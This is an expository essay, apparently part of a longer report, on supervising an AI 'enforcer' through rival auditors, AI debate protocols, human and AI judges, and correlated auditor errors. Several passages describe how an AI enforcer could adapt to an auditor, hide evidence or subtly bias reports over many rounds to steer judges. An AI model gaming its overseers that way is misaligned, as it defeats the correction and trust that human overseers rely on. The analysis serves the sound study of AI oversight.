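A council with partial access might achieve less than it seems to. Suppose it can expose one in three of the unlawful seizures that the enforcer clears. If the enforcer kept its old inquiry, wrong approvals would fall from 30 to 20. But an enforcer that expected this could loosen its inquiry and clear 45 unlawful seizures. The council would expose 15, and the judges would approve the other 30 along with the 30 lawful ones, as before. The council reduces wrong approvals only if it can expose more than 40 in 70, or about 57%, of the unlawful seizures. The number of errors a rival auditor finds is therefore a poor measure of its value if the enforcer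 can adjust to it.

### Debate between AI systems

AI systems might argue both sides when the evidence is too long or technical for people to assess. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers to a question, with a human judge choosing the winner. They hoped defending a false answer would be harder than exposing it.

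Suppose the enforcer's system reports that the two million items in its log include 900 refused departures. An opposing system that has the log disputes this, so the enforcer's system must give a separate total for each half of the log. If the overall figure is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. Repeating this 21 times narrows the dispute to a single item, which the judge can open. Debate would also help with the 20 clips of residents leaving freely that a random sample would probably miss, because the opponent only has to find one and show it to the judge.

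Irving, Christiano and Amodei expressed the idea in terms of computational complexity. If both systems play perfectly, a judge who can carry out only short computations can correctly decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after an enormous amount of time. The correct side can answer anything the other side could say, and the judge's last check comes out in the correct side's favour.

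The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must inspect, including bits of the evidence itself. In their cross-examination method, one system writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number and checks that step's output against its two inputs, which takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s steps. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate that number at around 20 for an input of a million bits. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list realistic debaters as an open problem.

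#### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Realistic debaters may be unable to find an error in an argument even when they can tell there is one. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater might produce an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false, without being able to identify the false step. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but a step picked at random has only a one in a thousand chance of being the false one.

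*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lets the opponent in a debate express doubt without having to locate the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The method works for arguments that are stable, meaning that their conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Its guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does.

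*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limits for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the other side loses, or choose one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

Their example concerns published papers that support a scientific claim, but the arithmetic also applies to families at a gate. Suppose the enforcer's system reports that guards turned back 66 of 99 families, and concludes that they turned back most. If the conclusion is false, guards turned back at most 49, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the system had reported 50 of 99, one false claim would change the conclusion,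 and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. It could instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single false claim.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case. If the debate divides claims d times, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, or 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. Repeating that debate 300 times would catch a false answer with 99% probability, while checking every smallest claim could take 99³, or about 970,000, checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgment is through asking questions and receiving answers. The honest strategy is best for each side whatever the other does.

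Some of the main claims in the gate case are of the sensitive kind. For example, the claim that nobody left freely all week is false if even one resident did. An opponent who knows of such a resident can easily refute the claim, but sampling doesn't help an opponent who only suspects that someone left.

#### Judges who make mistakes

These guarantees assume that the judge decides the final claim correctly. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that learn from a judge who is sometimes wrong. The systems see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. If they would make at most d mistakes while learning from a reliable judge, then for some problems k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner receives a label after each prediction, k wrong labels add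 roughly k mistakes over the long run. So if d is 10, each wrong verdict in a debate could cause something like ten mistakes instead of one.

Lechner and colleagues deliberately construct the worst problems and do not estimate how common they are. Still, the result is a warning for developers who train an enforcer on its judges' rulings, because a few rulings based on a misleading log could affect many later seizures. Lechner and colleagues also describe a problem on which opposed debaters are wrong half the time in the worst case, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Cooperation works there because both debaters are trying to find the true answer, and the council cannot assume that the enforcer is doing the same.

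Human judges' errors may also follow a pattern that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

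### The last check

Each of these protocols ends with a check that does not depend on the debaters' arguments. In the original proposal and in the two that address hidden flaws, a person judges one final claim directly. In cross-examination, the judge may also have to read a bit of the input. In the proofs, the source of such an answer is called an oracle. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that an oracle can represent human judgment, search results, sensor observations or the output of other software.

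At the gates, the last claim might be that a guard turned a family back at 7.40 on Tuesday evening. The judges check it by opening a clip that the enforcer recorded. The mathematical result still holds, but it now guarantees only that the ruling will agree with the enforcer's log. If the enforcer mislabelled the clip's date, or never recorded the family coming out an hour later, even two flawless debaters will lead the judges to the wrong answer.

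The proof by Li and colleagues that their protocol cannot be much improved shows why asking more questions doesn't solve this. They compare two worlds in which the oracle's answers differ only on a certain set of questions. A checker who never asks one of those questions behaves the same way in both worlds. If the enforcer supplies all the answers, and would supply the same ones whether or not the residents were captive, the judges cannot determine which world they are in by asking questions, and the separation is nominal for that finding.

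Debate could still greatly reduce the work of independent fact-finding. Instead of reviewing two million items, the judges could send a clerk to ask one family about one evening. Whether this works depends on how much evidence exists outside the log. Suppose the enforcer's case rests on 20 false items, and outsiders have evidence about one item in twenty. The chance that an outsider can contradict at least one of the 20 is then 64%. The opponent would need to know which item, and the judges would need the power to get the evidence.

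A reliable final check also leaves debaters free to choose which true statements to make. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that also suggests negligent maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide. In their formal model, a debater can bias each report too slightly to affect the verdict yet convey a great deal about the other matter over many rounds. They propose letting the opponent challenge a steady bias across several rounds. Over 100 rounds, this detects a bias about ten times smaller than a single-round check would, but the judge has more to verify. An enforcer could similarly win the gate case with accurate evidence that also convinces the judges that the settlement is violent, which might influence their next ruling.

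### Mistakes without a motive

The economic models assume that the informant understands its own evidence and uses it to get what it wants. An AI enforcer may instead be sincerely wrong, or at least wrong for reasons unrelated to winning.

Suppose an enforcer shows the judges every record it has, but its software misreads a quarter of the records of unlawful seizures as records of lawful ones. If half of all seizures are lawful and the enforcer has records for 80% of each kind, then out of 100 seizures it will correctly report 40 as lawful and wrongly report another 10, so one in five of its favourable records is false. Penalties for concealment would not lower this figure, because the enforcer conceals nothing.

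Judges who wrongly assume a motive will also misread silence. When this enforcer reports that it has no record, it has none, so the probability that the seizure was lawful stays at 1/2. Judges who suspected it of concealment would put the probability at 1/6 and would probably reverse the seizure. If they thought the enforcer was equally likely to be candid or strategic, they should put it at 1/4. They would struggle to do more than guess at those odds, because even developers may not know what goals a system learned in training.

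An opponent such as the council can still help catch the enforcer's innocent mistakes, because it has a reason to look for them even if the enforcer has no reason to hide them. But the council needs other evidence, or a way of reading the log that doesn't repeat the enforcer's error.

An interested informant predictably exaggerates in its own favour, so the judges know which way to correct. An error from a slow clock or a badly placed camera could favour either side, and the judges may have no reason to suspect it.

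## Experiments with human judges who hear one side, two sides or a machine's advice

Formal models of an informant with a stake in the decision mostly assume a judge who draws the right conclusion from whatever the informant says or withholds. People who judge real disputes start with expectations, get tired and find some speakers more convincing than others. Since the 1970s, researchers have given volunteers arguments from one advocate, arguments from two, or a computer's recommendation, and recorded their decisions. In most recent experiments, the researchers know the right answer, so they can count the judges' mistakes.

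### One presenter or two

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making*, asked whether opposed advocates protect a defendant from a judge who already expects him to be guilty. They wrote a case about a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl and may have exceeded the limits of self-defence. It had 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that his force was justified and half that it wasn't. College students sat as judges, and the researchers led half of them to expect guilt. Some panels of students heard all 50 statements from one person, while others heard the damaging ones from a prosecutor and the favourable ones from a defence lawyer.

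Among students who had not been led to expect a particular verdict, the number of presenters made no statistically significant difference. Among those led to expect guilt, significantly more decided that the man was guilty when a single person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when students with a single presenter had heard only the damaging statements.

Judges at the gates who have upheld a long run of seizures will probably expect the next one to be lawful too. A separate speaker for the council might keep them from deciding too early, even if the speaker has no evidence of its own.

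In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Damaska accepted the finding but denied that it showed which procedure is better at finding the truth. The students received statements of fact that they were apparently meant to take as true, so they never had to decide whether a witness was lying or mistaken. To Damaska this looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence. The case also had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. In the real systems that the single presenter stood for, such as those of continental Europe, the judge questions the witnesses himself, whereas every judge in the experiment only listened.

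Damaska thought that judges who question witnesses themselves are still prone to bias. Such a judge needs to know something about the case to ask useful questions, so he first reads a file of what the witnesses are likely to say. He forms a theory from the file, and then he may be more receptive to answers that fit it. If the gate judges prepare by reading the enforcer's 40-page summary, their first theory will be the enforcer's. Opposed lawyers distort evidence in other ways. They coach witnesses, whose memories may shift towards what the lawyer seems to want, and they may never bring up a fact that helps neither side.

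### How hard each side looks

Supporters of adversarial procedure also claim that partisans dig up more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, with 104 first-year law students acting as lawyers in a very similar case. The students bought facts from the experimenter in five rounds, and each fact cost more than the last. The researchers told half of the students to win for one party and made part of their pay depend on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also set the share of discovered facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

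Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral students in the same position bought about 20. With 50% or 75% in their favour, the two groups did not differ significantly. The judge also received about the same total number of different facts under every arrangement, between 18 and 20.

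But the mix of facts did change. When two partisans faced each other and the evidence favoured one of them by three to one, the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average and the stronger side 17. About 7 of the weaker side's facts (a quarter) and 13 of the stronger side's (three-quarters) would support the side that bought them. Since each side presented very little that hurt its own case, the judge would see about 20 facts, 7 of them (35%) for the weaker side. The actual share was about 36%, compared with the 25% that the researchers had set. With two neutral students, the share stayed at 25%.

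Lind and colleagues see this as protection in cases where the early evidence happens to be more one-sided than the full facts, because the losing party has a reason to keep looking. When the early evidence is representative, however, the extra searching makes a weak case look stronger than it is.

Pairing a partisan with a neutral student consistently helped the partisan. When the facts were evenly split, those presented to the judge favoured the partisan 60 to 40, and a 75 to 25 split became 88 to 12. That counts against a gate hearing in which the enforcer argues for its seizure and a neutral examiner presents everything else. Even if the examiner were perfectly fair, the evidence would still favour the enforcer, because nobody would be arguing for the other side.

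The losing side in the experiment had one advantage that the council would lack. The experimenter sold true facts to both sides at the same price, whereas the council would have to get most of its facts from its opponent.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) compared a procedure controlled by the parties with one controlled by the judge. The experiment varied who knew what, and measured how often hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. The judge-controlled procedure did better when the information was private, meaning roughly that one side knew something the other had no inkling of. The party-controlled procedure did better when the two sides' information was correlated, so that what one side knew gave it some idea of what the other was hiding.

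The gate case contains both kinds of information. Council members were at the settlement in the disputed week, so they know which residents walked out and can challenge a log that omits them. They don't know what alarm threshold the enforcer's software used. If the result carries over, the judges should let the council contest the events and should themselves question the enforcer's operator about the software.

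### Debate and consultancy with AI advisers

Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems revived the comparison between one advocate and two. They tested debate against consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be false and the judge can ask it questions.

The early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people argued over the meaning of a text that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard only one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the text from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered unaided. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging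 Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

#### Claims about COVID-19

Judges in those experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The researchers screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of the language model GPT-4o, which received relevant sources to cite. Judges gave an answer before and after each three-round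 session.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions, where they heard a single adviser. People with mainstream views did particularly badly in consultancy. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, and they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Sceptics improved under both arrangements, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them was small enough to be due to chance.

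The consultancy figures are the closest of these to the gate case, because those judges heard from one source with a position to defend. Combining the sessions shows how far a single adviser moved them:

| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the true answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the false answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

The adviser swayed judges about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Before hearing it, judges disagreed with its position 61% of the time when it was wrong and 38% when it was right, a gap of 23 points. Afterwards they disagreed 37% and 16% of the time, a gap of 21. So their ability to tell false cases from true ones came from what they already knew about COVID-19, and questioning the adviser did not improve it. The gate judges have no such prior knowledge of the disputed week.

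Among judges with mainstream views who began wrong and stayed wrong, confidence also rose more after a consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, than after a debate. Both groups were overconfident, but judges who had seen a debate were better at estimating how likely they were to be right. If a panel has heard only the enforcer, its certainty therefore gives the public little extra reason to believe it.

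#### Supersonic aircraft and mirror life

Carro and colleagues ran a larger, more recent study with 507 human judges. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. Roughly half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and no special source text. Each person judged only one case, so nothing learned in one debate could carry over to another.

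Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The debate result is weaker than it first appears. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. A group that starts below 50% can improve just by dropping its mistaken beliefs and guessing, which would give about 46 correct answers on average. Guessing would also produce 53 or more about one time in eleven. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not gain in this way. The final gap between the groups was about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The main reason to believe in the advantage of debate is that Rahman and colleagues found it too, with different people, subjects and advisers.

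After a debate on one statement, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same subject. These judges' accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for the debated statement, but their improvement over chance was not significant. If this result held up, a debate about one family at the gate might also help judges assess the other families.

After a debate, people who were more confident were more often right. Across the debate and group sessions, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A court could therefore send cases back for more evidence when its members are unsure. The members would need to judge their confidence after hearing both sides, since a lone adviser can raise confidence in a wrong answer.

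#### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues compared ways to combine individual answers into a group decision, which is relevant to courts with more than one judge. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes had more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any human arrangement in the study.

Most of that gain came from the debate. Individuals in the same sessions were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about one percentage point and a weighted vote about four. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of people who talked the case over after the debate. It went from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the case with two language models, each assigned to one of the answers, a change that could easily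 be due to chance.

Voting helps because people's mistakes tend to cancel out. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 66% of the time. Gate judges who read the same false entry in the enforcer's log are likely to make the same mistake, and then three votes are little more accurate than one.

#### AI systems as the judges

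If human judges are too slow for an enforcer that makes thousands of seizures, its operator may want to replace them with other AI systems. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, all of them less capable than the debaters on standard tests. These were the results for six models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) | Significant change? |
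|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | yes |

The AI judges started out far more accurate than the human judges, presumably because their training had covered these subjects. Most of them therefore had little room to improve, so the comparison with human judges is not quite fair. This does not easily explain why Gemma, a small open model, went from being right nearly three-quarters of the time to doing no better than chance after reading both sides. Consultancy also lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

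The researchers then instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief. Debate tended to strengthen that belief in Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and in GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An operator could not rely on one model's result to predict another's.

Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results on COVID-19 claims. Their human judges averaged 70.1% accuracy. Their AI judges averaged 78.5% when they played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and 69.8% when they did not. The two studies differed in several ways, including that Rahman's debaters had sources to cite.

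Finnveden and colleagues suggested that many copies of a stored AI judge could compare their views. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop was largest, from 92.6% to 81.9%, when two of the three copies had started with the right answer. In panels of copies without a consensus rule, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Simply adding more judges did not help. Copies of one judge would therefore do better to vote separately than to talk until they agree, and a mixture of models would do better still.

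### What the debaters were reading

Debate has helped most when the debaters had reliable sources. Michael, Khan and their colleagues gave both debaters the text each question was about, and Rahman and colleagues supplied references for claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. If a debater misquoted a source, its opponent could quote it correctly. Without such sources, results have been mixed. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

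Suppose somebody had altered one of the journal articles before a session on masks, swapping the results for cloth and surgical masks. Both debaters would have the altered article. The one arguing for the false answer could quote it accurately, and the other would find nothing in it to quote in reply. The judge would probably choose the wrong answer, and reasonably so, because it would have better support. None of these experiments tested the effect of altered sources, since the experimenters wanted the sources to be right.

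At the gates, the log takes the place of the journal article. An opponent who can read the log may or may not help the judge, depending on the stage at which the evidence went wrong.

Debate could plausibly correct both misleading summaries and missing clips. An opponent can play the footage behind a misleading summary, and has a strong reason to look for clips the enforcer left out, much as the law students bought more facts when they were losing.

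Debate can do much less about faults in recording and detection, because two AI debaters who both depend on the log can't recover an event missing from it. A council member who heard the threat in the kitchen could do better than either debater.

### Judges who receive a machine's recommendation

Some reviewers hear no argument and see only a computer's score or alert. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such a system instead of checking for oneself. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events. Students with a very reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to announce them, even though their instruments were correct. Many also followed the aid's instructions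 when the instruments contradicted them.

This suggests that an alert system can make judges worse at detecting things themselves, even when they have independent evidence. A gate judge with a second set of cameras might stop watching them if the enforcer's alerts were nearly always right.

Professional judges defer to a machine's advice less than this might suggest. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk score in some hearings on whether to release an arrested person before trial, but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) found from preliminary data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

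Ignoring advice helps only if the judge has a better basis for the decision. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, and appeared to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking but unhelpful details.

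A bail judge can get such information from the defendant and the lawyers in the courtroom, but the gate judges have only the enforcer's file. If they override the enforcer based on that file alone, they will probably resemble the 90%, and if they defer to it, they leave its mistakes in place. Better training might help them ignore unhelpful details, but it can't give them the kind of information the 10% had.

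Governments still often rely on a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such review. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some protect the official's discretion to override the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person has signed off on it. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence.

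In his article, Damaska proposed an experiment that could supply such evidence for an AI enforcer. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact that a viewer could observe, and have witnesses who had seen the film testify under each procedure. They could then compare each judge's findings with the list, and could also plant a lying witness. For the gates, they could film a week of arrivals and departures at a staged settlement, have an AI system log and summarise it, and introduce an error at one known stage, for example by deleting a clip or rewording a sentence in the summary. Some judges would see only the summary, some would hear an opponent with access to the log, and some would have a clerk who could telephone the people in the film. Each group's score would show which errors judges can catch under that procedure.

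## Tests of auditors, human and AI

A court that cannot check an enforcer's evidence could appoint an auditor. With two million items in the log, the auditor would probably be another AI system. The judges would then depend on the auditor, which would help them little if it made the same mistakes as the enforcer or had a reason to overlook them. Economists have tested how incentives affect the honesty of human auditors, and computer scientists have measured how often language models make the same mistakes.

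### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each factory chose and paid. Under strict rules, auditors needed scientific or engineering degrees, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Yet in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories, auditors and the state regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. With fees that low, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

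The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

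Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates (dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit when 59% did, according to J-PAL, the research network that supported the work. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of factories, while the colleges' measurements found only 19% in that range. Duflo and colleagues suggest that such readings attracted less attention than very low ones would have.

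Judges could look for a similar pattern in an enforcer's records. If its software scored settlements for signs of captivity, and many scores fell just above the level that permits a seizure, the judges would have a reason to investigate, though they would not know which scores were wrong.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat later adopted key parts of the system statewide.

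### What made the auditors truthful

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforced one another. If auditors had only been paid more, factories could still have bribed them. Back-checks alone would have given auditors little reason to change, because factories would still have hired the lenient ones. Random assignment would have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of the measurements. There is also some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further, but it does not come from the randomised comparison.

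Extra inspections by themselves did much less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the trial's funders, gave preliminary results from a parallel experiment. Inspection teams that included retired regulator staff raised the average number of visits from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent more citations and warnings but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. A rival auditor's findings might likewise have little effect on an enforcer if judges only noted them in a file.

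Fees can bias an AI auditor through the company that develops it. If the operators of AI enforcers choose which auditing system to buy, developers have a reason to sell them a lenient one. A court could remove that reason by assigning the system at random from an approved list and paying for it out of a common fund.

The Gujarat auditors could also measure the smoke themselves, and a college could measure it again ten days later. An auditor of the gate case might not have that option, because a back-check of the gates would have to happen during the disputed week, for example through unannounced visits by a clerk.

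Even in Gujarat, factories knew the date of each audit in advance and could have run their filters just for it. About three in ten factories submitted no audit report, and better incentives for auditors did not change that.

### When two auditors miss the same faults

Honest auditors can still make the same mistake. Suppose the enforcer's evidence contains 1,000 faults, and each of two AI auditors misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the second auditor will miss 10 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, so together they will miss only 1% of all the faults.

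If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their errors. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. Both auditors therefore miss 55 of the 1,000 faults instead of 10.

More auditors of the same kind may not help. The figure of 55 would arise if no auditor of this kind could detect about 53 of the faults and each missed 5% of the rest. A third auditor would then reduce the number of missed faults from 55 to 53, and further auditors would not reduce it below that. Pairing the first auditor with a much worse one, which missed 30% of the faults but erred independently, would leave only 30 missed. A court choosing a second auditor should therefore consider how much its mistakes differ from the first auditor's, as well as how few it makes.

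The judges will not be able to see the problem from the two auditors' findings. In the correlated case, each auditor finds 900 faults, and 855 of these appear on both lists. The judges might reason that the second auditor found 95% of the faults the first one found, so it probably finds 95% of all faults. Since it found 900, they would estimate a total of about 947. The two lists together contain 945, so the judges would conclude that only about two faults remained, when there were 55.

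A court could plant known faults to measure how often two auditors miss the same ones. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this might be impractical for pollution, since the regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute more. Planting faults in a copy of a log would be easier. Two auditors who each miss 10% of faults would both miss about two of 200 planted faults if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

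Planting false entries tests only for the kinds of fault someone has thought of, and it doesn't test whether the log is complete. To test that, the clerk could have volunteers leave through the gate at known times and then check whether their departures appear in the log.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap in language models. Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so chance alone explains agreement on 82% of questions. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

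error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the auditors agree 91% of the time, because both catch 85.5% of the faults and both miss 5.5%. Their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Agreement rises by only nine percentage points, from 82% to 91%, but the number of faults that both miss is multiplied by five and a half. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for how confident the models were and whether they chose the same wrong answer.

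They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make a model's mistakes different. An auditor from another company may therefore make many of the same mistakes as the enforcer.

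These models are now well behind the most capable ones, and none was tested on finding faults in an enforcer's records. Errors are also easier to compare on multiple-choice questions than in written findings. The results give a court reason to measure how much an enforcer's errors overlap with its auditor's, but the court cannot assume the overlap will be the same as in these tests.

Similarity also affects how one model grades another. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models favour their own output, which is known as self-preference. Evaluators often use a different model as the judge to avoid this. To test whether that was enough, Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example,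 a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

This can happen without any loyalty between the systems. If both the enforcer and the auditor mistake a quarantine for captivity, the auditor will draw the same conclusion from the footage and approve the seizure. The study found a correlation but did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

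A weaker auditor can be useful if it knows different things. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar. Some of the improvement came on questions that the larger model still got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead, so the smaller model had supplied knowledge that the larger one lacked.

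### A critic for a weaker AI judge

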